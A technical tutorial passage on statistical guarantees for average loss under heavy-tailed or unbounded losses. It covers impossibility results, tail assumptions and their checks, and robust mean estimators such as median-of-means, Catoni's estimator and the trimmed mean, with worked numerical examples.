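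Some uncertainty remains even with the limit, for the same reason as with a known ceiling. A system that loses about $3,800 with probability 0.00069, and nothing otherwise, just satisfies the limit and has a true average loss of $2.63. It produces 10,000 zero losses with probability 0.001, so no valid method that relies only on this assumption can give an upper bound below $2.63 on such a sample. The $2.63 equals √(10,000·ln(1/δ)/n), which grows with the assumed standard deviation and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

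### An error bound with an unknown σ

Some estimators of the mean, called sub-Gaussian, have an error of at most a constant times σ√(log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution with a finite variance. They can be computed without knowing the standard deviation σ. Their error bound is consistent with the theorem because it depends on σ, which is unknown. Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, emphasize that such a bound does not by itself give an interval that anyone can compute.

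In the example with the $100 million loss, σ is about $316,000, so the margin σ√(ln(1/δ)/n) is about $8,300, which easily covers the missing $1,000. But an evaluator whose sample contains no $100 million loss would calculate a standard deviation of at most about $50, which gives a margin of at most $1.31. The formula is correct for the true σ, and it fails here because the evaluator used an estimate instead.

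A better estimate of σ cannot solve this, because the variance is also the mean of a non-negative quantity, the squared deviation. We can use the sample to bound the variance from below, but not from above. Hammouda and colleagues likewise find a lower bound on σ² that holds for all distributions with finite variance, but their upper bound requires a further assumption.

### Why t-intervals and the bootstrap do not escape

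The t-interval is the sample average plus or minus a multiple of the sample standard deviation divided by √n. For the system with the $100 million loss, the interval lies within a few dollars of $50 in about 90% of samples, but the true average is $1,050. An interval with a stated failure probability of 0.1% therefore fails about 90% of the time. When the sample includes a $100 million loss, the interval is tens of thousands of dollars wide and contains the true average.

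The central limit theorem still holds for this system, but the sample size needed for a good Gaussian approximation depends on the distribution. Here it is well above 690,000, and for a loss ten times rarer it is ten times higher. Statisticians call a guarantee pointwise if the sample size it needs can depend on the distribution, and uniform if one sample size is large enough for every distribution in the family. The lecture notes show that the t-test has no uniform guarantee over distributions with finite variance. For any sample size, the test rejects a true hypothesis in 90% of samples under some such distribution, and in 99% under another.

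The bootstrap replaces the Gaussian approximation with simulation. It draws many new samples, with replacement, from the recorded losses and uses the spread of their averages to set the interval. If the recorded losses do not include a $100 million loss, none of the new samples will either, so the interval is again far too narrow. Zhu and Duchi describe the Gaussian, t-type and bootstrap methods as at most asymptotically valid. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) also starts from Bahadur and Savage's theorem, which it summarizes as "we can get a confidence set, but not a useful one". An improved bootstrap may fail less often on the distributions its designers tried, but that does not limit how often it fails on others.

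### What recent methods assume instead

Several recent methods give finite intervals that are valid at a fixed sample size, but each restricts the family of distributions. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) covers only data between 0 and 1. For such data, Gaffke's interval is asymptotically efficient, though another valid interval is never wider and sometimes narrower.

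Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2025), in *Can we have it all?*, replace the ceiling with a known limit K on the kurtosis, E[(ℓ − R)⁴]/σ⁴. They widen the usual Gaussian interval enough to cover the approximation's worst error, and the extra width becomes negligible as n grows. The widened interval is valid at every sample size, and its failure probability approaches δ uniformly over all distributions that satisfy the kurtosis limit.

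The kurtosis has no units, so the evaluator does not have to limit the loss in dollars. The limit restricts how much of the variance can come from rare events. If K is 1,000, events with a total probability of 1 in 100,000 can supply at most 10% of the variance. The system with the $100 million loss has a kurtosis of about 100,000, so this limit would exclude it. But no value of K allows the Pareto loss with tail index 3, because its fourth moment is infinite, which makes the assumption severely restrictive for someone who expects heavy tails.

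A limit on the ratio σ/R, the coefficient of variation, is a weaker requirement. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* uses it to obtain a finite upper limit on the average of a non-negative loss. In the paper's simulations with heavy-tailed losses, bounds based on the central limit theorem failed far too often, while the new bound performed well. But those simulations estimated the ratio from the sample, which the theorem does not allow. One of the heavy-tailed test distributions, the square of a t-distributed variable with four degrees of freedom, has infinite variance, so no finite limit on the ratio exists and the theorem does not guarantee the encouraging results there.

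Hammouda and colleagues measure directly how much of the variance a sample can reveal. Let ξ = (ℓ − R)/σ be the standardized loss. Their parameter α is the largest γ for which

E[ξ² · 1(ξ² ≤ nγ/log(1/δ))] ≥ γ

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Roughly, α is the share of the variance that comes from deviations of moderate size. They call nα the effective sample size. For the Pareto loss in the running example, α is about 0.88, so 10,000 episodes are worth about 8,800. For the system with the $100 million loss, α is about 0.00001, and 10,000 episodes are worth a tenth of one episode.

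If the evaluator knows a lower bound on α, and nα is at least a constant times log(1/δ), a valid interval exists with length of order σ√(log(1/δ)/(nα)). To construct it, Hammouda and colleagues divide the sample into blocks, compute each block's average squared deviation from a sub-Gaussian estimate of the mean, and take the median of these averages. With high probability the median is at least ασ²/4, so dividing it by α/4 gives an upper bound on the unknown variance σ².

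On mixtures with α = 1, 0.25 and 0.1, the new intervals kept their stated coverage but were wider than t-intervals and those from an earlier method by Devroye and colleagues, which requires sample averages to be about equally likely to fall above and below the true mean. As α fell, both older methods missed the true mean more often than stated. The new method assumed α ≥ 0.25 throughout, so the theorem does not guarantee its coverage at α = 0.1.

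Hammouda and colleagues also prove that nobody can learn α from the data. Their proof uses two mixtures that share a main component but have different rare components, each with probability log(1/δ)/n. A sample contains no draws from the rare component with probability about δ. An interval that is valid for a low α must therefore stay wide even when the data come from a distribution with a high α. An evaluator who wants the shorter interval has to justify the higher α with knowledge from outside the sample.

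## Choosing an assumption about the tail and checking it

An evaluator who doesn't know an upper bound on the loss can instead assume a limit on how often large losses occur or how much they contribute to a moment. In the table below, each assumption implies all those beneath it. The last column gives a margin of error for the plain sample average of one fixed predictor's losses, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where L = ln(2/δ). Entries marked "order" omit a constant.

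| Assumption | Definition | A loss that satisfies it | A loss that violates it | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 0 ≤ ℓ ≤ B | 0–1 loss | Absolute value of a Gaussian error | B√(L/(2n)) |
| Sub-Gaussian | E[exp(λ(ℓ − R))] ≤ exp(λ²s²/2) for all λ | Absolute value of a Gaussian error | Square of a Gaussian error | s√(2L/n) |
| Sub-exponential | The same, but only for \|λ\| ≤ 1/b | Square of a Gaussian error | Fourth power of a Gaussian error | The larger of s√(2L/n) and 2bL/n |
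| Sub-Weibull, θ < 1 | P(ℓ ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−(t/K)^θ) | Fourth power of a Gaussian error (θ = 1/2) | Lognormal | Order K√(L/n) + K·L^(1/θ)/n |
| p-th moment, p > 2 | E[ℓᵖ] ≤ mₚ | Lognormal | Pareto, a = 3 (for p = 3) | Order (mₚ/δ)^(1/p)/√n |
| Second moment | E[ℓ²] ≤ m₂ | Pareto, a = 3 | Pareto, a = 1.8 | √(m₂/(nδ)) |
| p-th moment, 1 < p < 2 | E[ℓᵖ] ≤ mₚ | Pareto, a = 1.8 (for p = 1.5) | Pareto, a = 1 | Order (mₚ/(δ·nᵖ⁻¹))^(1/p) |

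A weaker assumption widens the margin most when δ is small. In the running example, with δ = 0.001, the margin is $3.90 if the loss is sub-Gaussian with s = $100, and $31.60 if the evaluator knows only that the mean squared loss is at most 10,000. Reducing δ to one in a million raises the first margin to $5.40 and the second to $1,000. The second margin comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which Lugosi and Mendelson describe as essentially the best available for the plain average when only the variance is known.

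A sub-Gaussian loss is different from a sub-Gaussian estimator, which achieves a similar margin for every loss with a finite variance. Requiring the loss itself to be sub-Gaussian is a strong condition. Lugosi and Mendelson note that, if s is a fixed multiple of σ, it amounts to requiring the p-th root of E|ℓ − R|ᵖ to be at most a constant times σ√p for every p ≥ 2.

The sub-Weibull family covers tails between the exponential and the power law, and *Sharper Sub-Weibull Concentrations* (2021) gives a concentration inequality for sums of such variables. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the family to the possibly heavy-tailed scores that a reward model gives to a language model's answers. It uses θ as in the table, so θ = 2 means sub-Gaussian and θ = 1 means sub-exponential. *Sub-Weibull distributions*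 (Vladimirova, Girard and colleagues, 2019), which proposed the class, defines θ as the reciprocal of this, so a larger θ there means a heavier tail.

*A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2024) proves upper bounds on the true average loss when the loss has a bounded p-th moment. The bounds include a term that shrinks like n^(−(p−1)/p), which is 1/√n for p = 2 and approaches 1/n as p grows. They also multiply the sample average by a factor above 1, so the faster rate does not apply to the gap between the true and sample averages. That gap typically shrinks like 1/√n for any loss with a positive, finite variance.

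Two other assumptions fall outside this ordering. One limits the ratio between two moments. The other, the small-ball condition, requires predictors to differ noticeably on a minimum share of cases.

### The plain average under sub-exponential tails

Suppose that the evaluator knows values of s and b for which the sub-exponential condition holds. Markov's inequality, applied as in Hoeffding's proof, gives for any λ between 0 and 1/b

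P(R̂ − R ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−n(λε − λ²s²/2))

The best choice would be λ = ε/s². The condition permits it when ε ≤ s²/b, and the bound is then exp(−nε²/(2s²)), the same as for a sub-Gaussian loss. For larger ε, the best permitted choice is λ = 1/b, and the exponent becomes −n(ε/b − s²/(2b²)). Since s²/b is now less than ε, this is at most −nε/(2b). Together,

P(R̂ − R ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−(n/2)·min(ε²/s², ε/b))

Negative values of λ give the same bound in the other direction. Allowing δ/2 for each direction gives the margin in the table.

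An exponentially distributed loss with a mean of $70.71 has a mean square of 10,000 and satisfies the condition with s = $100 and b = $141. The s term is $3.90 and the b term is only $0.21, so the margin is the same as for a sub-Gaussian loss with s = $100. The exponential tail would change the margin only if b were above about $2,565.

*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) treats the three strongest assumptions as cases of one condition, that a known convex function ψ(λ) bounds the logarithm of the exponential moment from above. The one-sided margin is then the smallest value of (ln(1/δ)/n + ψ(λ))/λ over the permitted λ. A two-sided bound of this kind is impossible for any heavy-tailed loss, even a lognormal one, which has finite moments of every order.

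### Envelopes for a whole class

Bounding a moment of each predictor's loss does not guarantee that every sample average in a class is close to its true average. Suppose cases are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the class has one predictor for every interval within that range. The predictor for an interval of length q has a loss of 1/√q on cases inside the interval and zero elsewhere. Every predictor then has a mean squared loss of 1 and a true average loss of √q. But for any sample of 10,000 cases, the class includes a predictor whose interval has length 10⁻¹² and contains an observed case. Its average loss is at least 100 on the sample, while its true average loss is one millionth.

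An envelope prevents this. It is a function F with a finite expected value that satisfies F(z) ≥ ℓ(h, z) for every predictor h and case z. Because the expected value is finite, some threshold M is high enough that the cases with F above M contribute less than ε to it. Those cases then contribute less than ε to every predictor's true average loss and, in a large enough sample, hardly more than ε to any predictor's sample average. On the remaining cases no loss exceeds M, so the uniform bounds for bounded losses apply. A finite expected value alone gives no rate, because it doesn't limit how large M must be. If the second moment of F is at most m, then M = m/ε is high enough.

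With importance weighting and a 0–1 loss, the weight w is an envelope with expected value 1, but it may be unbounded and its second moment may be infinite. If the original loss is unbounded, even the smallest envelope can have an infinite expected value. That expected value is the average, over the target population, of the largest loss that any predictor in the class would incur on each case. For squared error and linear predictors with unlimited coefficients, this largest loss is infinite unless all the inputs are zero. Cortes and colleagues therefore assume a bound on a moment of each predictor's loss, which can support an upper bound on the true average without an envelope.

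### Where common losses fall

Squaring a prediction error halves its sub-Weibull parameter θ, because a variable is sub-Weibull exactly when a suitable power of its absolute value is sub-exponential (*Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference*, 2020). Squared error is therefore sub-exponential if the prediction errors are Gaussian. If they have exponential tails, squared error has θ = 1/2 and is heavy-tailed.

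Squaring a variable with a Pareto tail halves its tail index. If the noise has a tail index of 3, squared error has an index of 1.5, so its mean is finite but its variance is infinite. The noise must have an index above 4 for squared error to have finite variance.

The tail of the log loss depends on how well the model's probabilities match the true ones. Suppose no token's true probability is more than C times the probability the model gives it. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the loss exceeds t bits with probability at most C·V·2⁻ᵗ, so the loss is sub-exponential. For V = 50,000 and C = 1, a loss above 40 bits has probability below 5 in 100 million. But if the model gives zero probability to a token that can occur, the true average loss is infinite and none of the assumptions in the table holds.

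Importance weights can fall almost anywhere on the ladder, even when both populations are Gaussian. Let σ_P be the standard deviation in the target population P and σ_Q the standard deviation in the sampled population Q. If the standard deviations are equal but the means differ, the weights are lognormal. If the means are equal and σ_Q is larger, the weights are bounded. If σ_Q is smaller, the weights have a power-law tail with index

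a = 1/(1 − σ_Q²/σ_P²)

The index is above 2 when σ_Q is more than about 0.71σ_P. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) derives the same condition for a finite variance and reports experiments with classifiers trained on weighted data from mixtures of Gaussians. With σ_Q = 0.75σ_P, which gives an index of about 2.3, the test error fell fairly quickly as the training set grew. With σ_Q = 0.3σ_P, which gives an index of about 1.1, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training cases.

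### Plots and estimates of the tail

To draw a moment plot, the evaluator divides the largest ℓᵖ so far by the sum of all the ℓᵖ so far at each sample size. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains that this ratio tends to zero if the p-th moment is finite. For the Pareto loss with tail index 3, the largest of 10,000 squared losses is typically about 1.5% of the sum. The fourth powers have an infinite expected value, and the largest is on average at least a quarter of their sum, even in huge samples.

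The plot cannot show rare, large losses that the sample has missed. Suppose the earlier system, which loses $100 million in one episode out of 100,000, has other losses spread evenly between $0 and $100. About 90% of samples of 10,000 episodes contain no $100 million loss, and in those samples the largest squared loss is only about 0.03% of the sum of the squared losses.

The Hill estimator measures the tail index directly. If a loss has a Pareto tail above a threshold u, then ln(ℓ/u) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/a for losses above u. The estimator takes the (k+1)-th largest loss as the threshold and averages over the k losses above it:

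ξ̂ = (1/k)·[ln ℓ₍₁₎ + … + ln ℓ₍ₖ₎] − ln ℓ₍ₖ₊₁₎

Here ℓ₍₁₎ is the largest loss, and ξ̂ estimates ξ = 1/a, which many papers also call the tail index. The variance is finite when ξ is below 1/2. The standard error of ξ̂ is about ξ/√k. With k = 100 and ξ̂ = 1/3, the 95% interval for a runs from about 2.5 to 3.7.

This interval ignores bias. A small k leaves few observations, while a large k includes losses from the middle of the distribution, where the Pareto form may not hold. *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017) states that the estimator converges to the true value only if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero, but this condition does not determine which k to use for 10,000 losses. The ordinary bootstrap does not solve the problem because, according to *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks* (2011), it fails to capture the bias.

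Practitioners usually draw a Hill plot, which shows the estimate against k (preferably on a logarithmic scale), and choose k where the curve is roughly flat. Neighbouring estimates share nearly all their observations, so we should expect some flatness even when the estimates are wrong. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) tried an automatic rule for choosing k on rainfall data. The rule selected the 54 largest observations when k could range over all non-zero rainfall, but the 20 largest when k had to be below 1,000. The estimates of ξ were nearly the same, at 0.29 and 0.28.

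Lévy-stable distributions with a parameter α below 2 have a tail index of α and infinite variance. *Levy-stable distributions revisited* simulated samples from them and found that the Hill estimator considerably overestimates the index when α is close to 2. An estimated index above 2 therefore does not prove that the variance is finite.

Another common plot shows the average excess over a threshold against the threshold, and it rises in a straight line for a Pareto loss. Klar (2023), in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, points out that this plot is meaningless if the true average is infinite. The plot also rises for lognormal losses. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) concludes that such plots can rule out a Pareto distribution but often can't distinguish a Pareto from a lognormal.

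Moment assumptions are hard to check because moments depend on the far tail, which a sample may not reach. A Weibull loss with θ = 1/2 has finite moments of every order, whereas a Pareto loss with index 3 has no finite third moment. Yet in a sample of 10,000, the largest Weibull loss is typically about 42 times the average loss, while the largest Pareto loss is only about 14 times the average. The Pareto ratio overtakes the Weibull ratio at a sample size of around six million.

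### Why no test certifies a moment limit

The Bahadur–Savage argument, applied to squared losses, also rules out a useful test of whether the mean squared loss is at most 10,000. Adding a rare enough and large enough loss to a system within the limit puts it over the limit but changes almost none of its samples. So if a test has at most probability δ of certifying any system above the limit, it also has at most probability δ of certifying a system within it.

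Statisticians have nevertheless proposed tests for finite moments. *Subordinated Gaussian Random Fields* (2020) traces them back to Mandelbrot in 1963 and applies a recent bootstrap version to 10 million simulated values. The test in *Testing Finite Moment Conditions for the Consistency and the Root-N Asymptotic Normality* (2020) starts from the hypothesis that the moment is finite. A rejection is evidence against that assumption, but a failure to reject does not establish it. Trapani's 2016 test starts from the hypothesis that the moment is infinite, so a rejection is evidence that the moment is finite. But the test's error rate is guaranteed only as the sample grows, and the argument above still applies at any fixed sample size. When *Measuring productivity dispersion* (2019) used Trapani's test on productivity data, it failed to reject an infinite variance for almost every country and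 period.

A valid confidence interval for the tail index also requires outside knowledge. Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile*, study distributions whose tails deviate from the Pareto form by at most A·tᵖ at tail probability t, where A and p are positive (p is not the order of a moment here). They prove that, for large samples, an interval valid for all such distributions near a given Pareto must have expected length at least a constant times the worst bias these deviations can cause. So one cannot use the data to establish that the bias is small and shorten the interval accordingly.

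Sasaki and Wang widen the usual interval by the worst-case bias, which requires values for A and p. As a rule of thumb, they choose values that limit the bias to 10% of ξ. With k = 100 and an estimate of 1/3 for ξ, the 95% interval for a then runs from about 2.3 to 4.3. In their simulations, the usual interval contained the true value far too rarely, while the wider one was reliable. Carpentier and Kim (2013) obtain intervals that adapt to the data in *Adaptive confidence intervals for the tail coefficient*, but only under a narrower model of how the tail departs from a Pareto.

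Knowing that the tail index a is above 2 guarantees a finite variance but doesn't give a numerical bound on it. If 1% of losses exceed $268 and the tail above that is exactly Pareto, the losses in that tail contribute about 2,150 to the mean squared loss when a = 3 and about 5,500 when a = 2.3. The contribution grows without limit as a approaches 2.

Splitting the data keeps an evaluator from choosing a moment limit to fit the same losses used to compute the bound. An evaluator who picks the lowest limit that fits the observed losses will tend to set it too low. If the evaluator uses 5,000 episodes to choose the limit and another 5,000 to compute the bound, the bound is valid as long as the limit holds. But both halves can easily miss the same rare losses. An event with probability 1 in 100,000 that is absent from one half has a 95% chance of being absent from the other.

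### Arguments from outside the sample

A physical or contractual cap on the loss can justify a moment limit even when the cap is too high for Hoeffding's inequality to give a useful bound. Suppose that losses in the running example never exceed $50, except in incidents for which a contract limits liability to $8,000. If such incidents occur in at most one episode in 10,000, the mean squared loss is at most 50² + 8,000²/10,000, or 8,900, which is within the assumed limit of 10,000.

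Data can support the limit on how often incidents occur, because whether an incident happens is a 0–1 quantity. If incidents occurred in more than one episode out of 10,000, the probability of seeing none in 70,000 independent earlier episodes would be below 0.001. The evaluator must add this 0.001 to the failure probability of the final bound. The cost limit still has to come from the contract, which must cover every kind of incident. The contract limits only what the insured party pays, so the guarantee does not cover harm to others beyond $8,000.

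Knowing how the losses are generated can replace assuming a cap on them. An evaluator who designed the sampling scheme may know both populations exactly, and can then calculate the moments of the importance weights. For two Gaussian populations with equal means and σ_Q = 0.75σ_P, the weights are unbounded, but their second moment is about 1.59. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri show that this value also bounds the second moment of the weighted loss when the original loss lies between 0 and 1, so the moment assumption follows from a calculation. If the evaluator has estimated the two populations from data, the calculation is only as reliable as those estimates are in the tails.

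### Signs that the assumption was wrong

Data can refute a moment limit but cannot confirm one. If the mean squared loss is at most 10,000, the chance that any of 10,000 losses exceeds x dollars is at most 10⁸/x². A single loss above about $316,000 therefore contradicts the assumption at the 0.001 level. A loss of $30,000 is weaker evidence, since the probability of one that large can be as high as 11% under the assumption. Zhu and Duchi's test for the mean of non-negative data, applied to the squared losses, uses the whole sample and can reject the limit even if no single loss is large enough to do so.

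A sample variance that keeps jumping as data arrive suggests an infinite variance. It drifts down for a while, and then one new loss pushes it above all its earlier values. For a Pareto loss with index 1.5, the sample variance typically more than doubles each time the sample grows tenfold. The warning sign is that each new largest loss makes up a large share of the sum of squares when it arrives. A new largest loss alone is not a warning, because doubling a sample produces one half the time for any continuous distribution.

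An evaluator who sees these signs should not raise the limit just to fit the sample, because a limit chosen that way has the same defect as a ceiling set at the largest observed loss.

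## Estimating one average loss: median-of-means, Catoni's estimator and the trimmed mean

If an evaluator has justified a limit on the mean squared loss, the plain average of the 10,000 recorded losses in the running example has a guaranteed margin of about $31.60. Other estimators have margins as low as $3.90 with the same losses and the same assumption. These margins limit both overestimates and underestimates.

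### Why the plain average has a wide margin

The $31.60 is Chebyshev's margin, σ/√(nδ), and a better proof would barely reduce it. In *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, Catoni (2010) constructed a distribution that nearly attains this margin. Its values are −nη, 0 and nη, and each extreme value has probability σ²/(2n²η²). A single extreme value among n cases moves the sample average by η. With n = 10,000, σ = $100 and δ = 0.001, the average's error is at least $31.58 with probability 0.001, while Chebyshev's margin is $31.62.

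The same thing can happen when losses are never negative. Suppose a system loses $316,000 in one episode out of 10 million and nothing otherwise. Its mean squared loss is just within the limit of 10,000, and its true average loss is about three cents. About one in 1,000 samples of 10,000 episodes contains a $316,000 loss, and the sample average is then $31.60.

Catoni suggests two reasons why statisticians took so long to notice that they could improve on the plain average. Its weakness disappears if the distribution stays fixed while the sample grows, and expected squared error doesn't reveal it. The plain average has an expected squared error of σ²/n for every distribution with variance σ², and no estimator has a lower worst case over a family that includes the Gaussians.

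The weakness matters most when δ is very small, as it must be when comparing many predictors. Catoni's example is choosing 10 parameters out of 100, which allows about 17 trillion choices. To keep the overall failure probability at 5%, each estimate's failure probability must be at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. With σ = $100 and 10,000 cases, Chebyshev's margin is then about $19 million, while the margin of Catoni's estimator is about $8.30.

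### Median-of-means

The median-of-means estimator limits the damage from a huge loss by confining it to one part of the sample:

1. Without looking at the losses, divide the n cases into k blocks of m = n/k cases each.
2. Compute the average loss in each block.
3. Report the median of the k averages.

The estimate can be far off only if at least half of the block averages are far off. Each block average has a standard deviation of σ/√m, so by Chebyshev's inequality it misses the true average R by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4. The expected number of blocks that miss is therefore at most k/4. Whether a block misses is a 0–1 quantity, so Hoeffding's inequality applies even though the losses have no ceiling. It shows that k/2 or more blocks miss with probability at most exp(−k/8). Taking k = 8·ln(1/δ), rounded up, gives the result that Lugosi and Mendelson state: with probability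 at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

σ·√(32·ln(1/δ)/n)

In the running example, this means 56 blocks of 178 episodes, with 32 episodes left over, and a margin of about $15. Chebyshev's inequality is weak only at small failure probabilities, and here each block needs only a failure probability of 1/4. The median misses by more than the margin only if at least half of the block means do, which is much less likely.

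Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015), in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, use fewer blocks, only ln(1/δ) rounded up, which is seven here. Each block then has 1,428 episodes, which makes its average more accurate, but four bad blocks are now enough to spoil the median. Their proof gives a margin of $14.40. Computing the binomial probability exactly, instead of bounding it, reduces the margin further. With nine blocks of 1,111 episodes, the median can miss by more than the margin only if at least five block averages do. If each does so with probability at most 10.25%, the probability that five or more do is just under 0.001, and Chebyshev's inequality then gives a margin of about $9.40. Much of the original $15 therefore comes from loose bounds in the proof.

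The evaluator needs δ to choose the number of blocks, but needs σ only to compute the margin. Median-of-means also works when the variance is infinite, though its error then shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

### Catoni's estimator

The plain average is the number θ at which the deviations ℓᵢ − θ add up to zero. Catoni's estimator is the θ that solves a similar equation, in which large deviations count for less:

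ψ(α(ℓ₁ − θ)) + … + ψ(α(ℓₙ − θ)) = 0

Here α is a positive scale that the evaluator chooses, and ψ is an increasing function, called the influence function, that satisfies

−ln(1 − x + x²/2) ≤ ψ(x) ≤ ln(1 + x + x²/2)

One choice of ψ takes the upper limit for positive x and the lower limit for negative x. This ψ(x) is almost equal to x near zero, so ordinary losses count almost in full, but it grows only logarithmically for large x. With the best α for the running example, 1/α is about $2,570. A deviation of $100 then counts as $99.97, $1,000 as $981, $10,000 as about $6,480 and $316,000 as about $23,000. In the unlucky sample with a single $316,000 loss, the estimate is $2.30, while the plain average is $31.60.

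The two limits on ψ avoid the infinite exponential moments that defeat Hoeffding's proof for heavy-tailed losses. Since exp(ψ(x)) is at most 1 + x + x²/2, its expected value depends only on the mean and the variance of the loss, however heavy the tail. Multiplying over n independent cases gives, for any fixed θ,

E[exp(Σψ(α(ℓᵢ − θ)))] ≤ exp(nα(R − θ) + (nα²/2)·(σ² + (R − θ)²))

By Markov's inequality, the sum Σψ(α(ℓᵢ − θ)) is then below the exponent on the right plus ln(2/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ/2. As θ rises above R, this upper limit falls. If we ignore the small term (R − θ)², it reaches zero at

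θ₊ = R + ασ²/2 + ln(2/δ)/(nα)

The sum is therefore negative at θ₊. Because it falls as θ increases, the solution of Catoni's equation must lie below θ₊. The lower limit on ψ gives the matching result on the other side, so the margin is

ασ²/2 + ln(2/δ)/(nα)

A larger α reduces the influence of large losses, which shrinks the second term, but it distorts ordinary deviations more, which enlarges the first. The best compromise is α = √(2·ln(2/δ)/(nσ²)), and the margin is then

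σ·√(2·ln(2/δ)/n)

In the running example the margin is $3.90, the same as the plain average would have if the loss were sub-Gaussian with s = $100. Including the term we ignored replaces n with n − 2·ln(2/δ), which changes the margin by less than 0.1%.

Gupta, Hopkins and Price (2024) explain in *Beyond Catoni* why a threshold of this size makes sense. By Chebyshev's inequality, on average at most about 15 of the 10,000 episodes have a loss more than $2,570 from the mean. A count that small varies too much to be informative at a failure probability of 0.001, so reducing the influence of those losses discards little useful information.

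Catoni's estimator, unlike median-of-means, requires a value for σ. An upper bound is enough, and the guarantee then holds with that bound in place of σ. Suppose the evaluator sets α for σ = $100, which gives a guarantee of $3.90. If the true value of σ is $20, the error is at most about $2, though the evaluator can still claim only $3.90. If the true value is $300, the error may be as large as about $19.60, so the $3.90 guarantee is false, but the estimator does not fail completely.

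An easy way to compute Catoni's estimate is to start from the plain average and repeatedly add (1/(αn))·Σψ(α(ℓᵢ − θ)) to the current estimate θ. Two rounds were enough in all of Catoni's experiments.

### The trimmed mean

Statisticians have long protected averages by leaving out the most extreme observations at each end. Lugosi and Mendelson credit Oliveira and Orenstein with proving that this gives a sub-Gaussian estimator for every distribution with a finite variance, if the fraction left out is proportional to log(1/δ)/n. They analyse a simpler version that splits the sample. Despite its name, it clips extreme losses instead of leaving them out:

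1. Divide the sample into two halves of N cases and set ε = 16·ln(8/δ)/(3N).
2. In the first half, find the thresholds that cut off a fraction ε of the losses at each end.
3. In the second half, replace every loss beyond a threshold by that threshold, and average.

In the running example, N is 5,000 and ε is 0.96%, so the thresholds are roughly the 48th smallest and 48th largest losses in the first half.

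The proof has to control the thresholds, the bias from clipping and the random error of the clipped average. Bernstein's inequality, applied to counts of cases in the first half of the sample, shows that with high probability the upper threshold is set where a new loss has a chance of between ε/2 and 2ε of exceeding it. The same holds for falling below the lower threshold. Clipping therefore affects few cases, and the variance limit restricts how much they can contribute to the average, which keeps the bias to the order of σ√ε. The clipped losses also lie within about σ√(2/ε), or $1,440, of the true average, so Bernstein's inequality applies to their average too. The sample is split because this step requires thresholds that don't depend on the losses being averaged.

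The published margin is 9σ·√(ln(8/δ)/N), which is $38 in the running example and wider than Chebyshev's margin for the plain average. Much of its width comes from loose rounding in the proof. Clipping at the top lowers the estimate and clipping at the bottom raises it, so the two biases partly cancel. Each is at most about $14, so their combined effect is also at most about $14. The random error adds less than $7, so a more careful version of the same argument gives a margin of about $21.

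### Proven margins and typical errors

The table gives the margins that follow from the published theorems for 10,000 episodes and σ = $100. The last column shows the plain average's margin for Gaussian losses, which is the smallest margin any estimator can achieve.

| δ | Plain average (Chebyshev) | Median-of-means | Catoni | Split-sample trimmed mean | Gaussian losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
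| 0.05 | $4.50 | $9.80 | $2.70 | $29 | $2.00 |
| 0.001 | $31.60 | $15 | $3.90 | $38 | $3.30 |
| 1 in a million | $1,000 | $21 | $5.40 | $51 | $4.90 |

The published margin for median-of-means is smaller than Chebyshev's only when δ is below about 0.006, and the one for the trimmed mean only when δ is below about 0.00065. The last row applies to someone who compares 1,000 systems with an overall failure probability of 0.001, and the plain average is useless there.

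The theorems guarantee these margins even for the worst distribution with the given σ, so a method with a smaller margin need not have a smaller typical error. Lugosi and Mendelson cite a result of Minsker and Strawn that applies when the losses have a finite third moment and the number of blocks grows more slowly than √n. In large samples, the error of median-of-means is then close to Gaussian, with π/2 times the variance of the plain average. Its typical error is therefore about 25% larger, or $1.25 here compared with the plain average's standard error of $1. Gupta and colleagues argue that such constants are one reason these methods are little used in practice. For Gaussian data, the plain average needs about 36% fewer cases than the median for the same accuracy.

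Catoni ran simulations to test whether his estimator reduces rare, large errors only by making typical errors larger. One test distribution was a mixture of three Gaussians in which 10% of the cases had a standard deviation of 30 and the rest a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 samples of 100 cases each, his estimator had smaller errors than the plain average at every probability level. With 1,000 cases per sample, the two had similar errors. He also plotted the ordinary median of the cases, which converged to a different value because the distribution's median differs from its mean. On Gaussian samples, his estimator coincided with the plain average. On a more strongly skewed mixture, typical errors did not improve, and only a moderate choice of δ avoided a trade-off between typical and rare errors. Catoni notes that more extensive experiments would be needed to tell whether this holds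 in general.

### How much better an estimator could be

Catoni's margin of $3.90 is within 19% of the best possible. He proves that for any estimator there is a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ on which it does no better than the plain average, whose margin there is $3.29. The running example rules out Gaussian losses because they can be negative, but it allows a system that loses $1,000 in 1% of episodes. That system's losses have a standard deviation of almost $100 and their sample average is nearly Gaussian, so a limit of about $3 applies there too.

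Devroye and colleagues use a simpler construction, based again on a sample that contains only zeros. Take two distributions that both give zero with probability 1 − p. Otherwise the first gives c and the second gives −c, so their means are cp and −cp. Choose p so that a sample of n cases consists entirely of zeros with probability δ. On that sample an estimator returns one number, which must be at least cp away from one of the two means. For that distribution, the error is at least cp with probability at least δ. Choosing c to make the standard deviation equal to σ gives

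cp ≥ σ·√(ln(1/δ)/n)

which is about $2.60 in the running example. The argument covers every estimator, including those designed for one particular δ, and it shows that √(ln(1/δ)/n) is the right form for the margin. If the variance is infinite, the same construction rules out a margin that shrinks like 1/√n.

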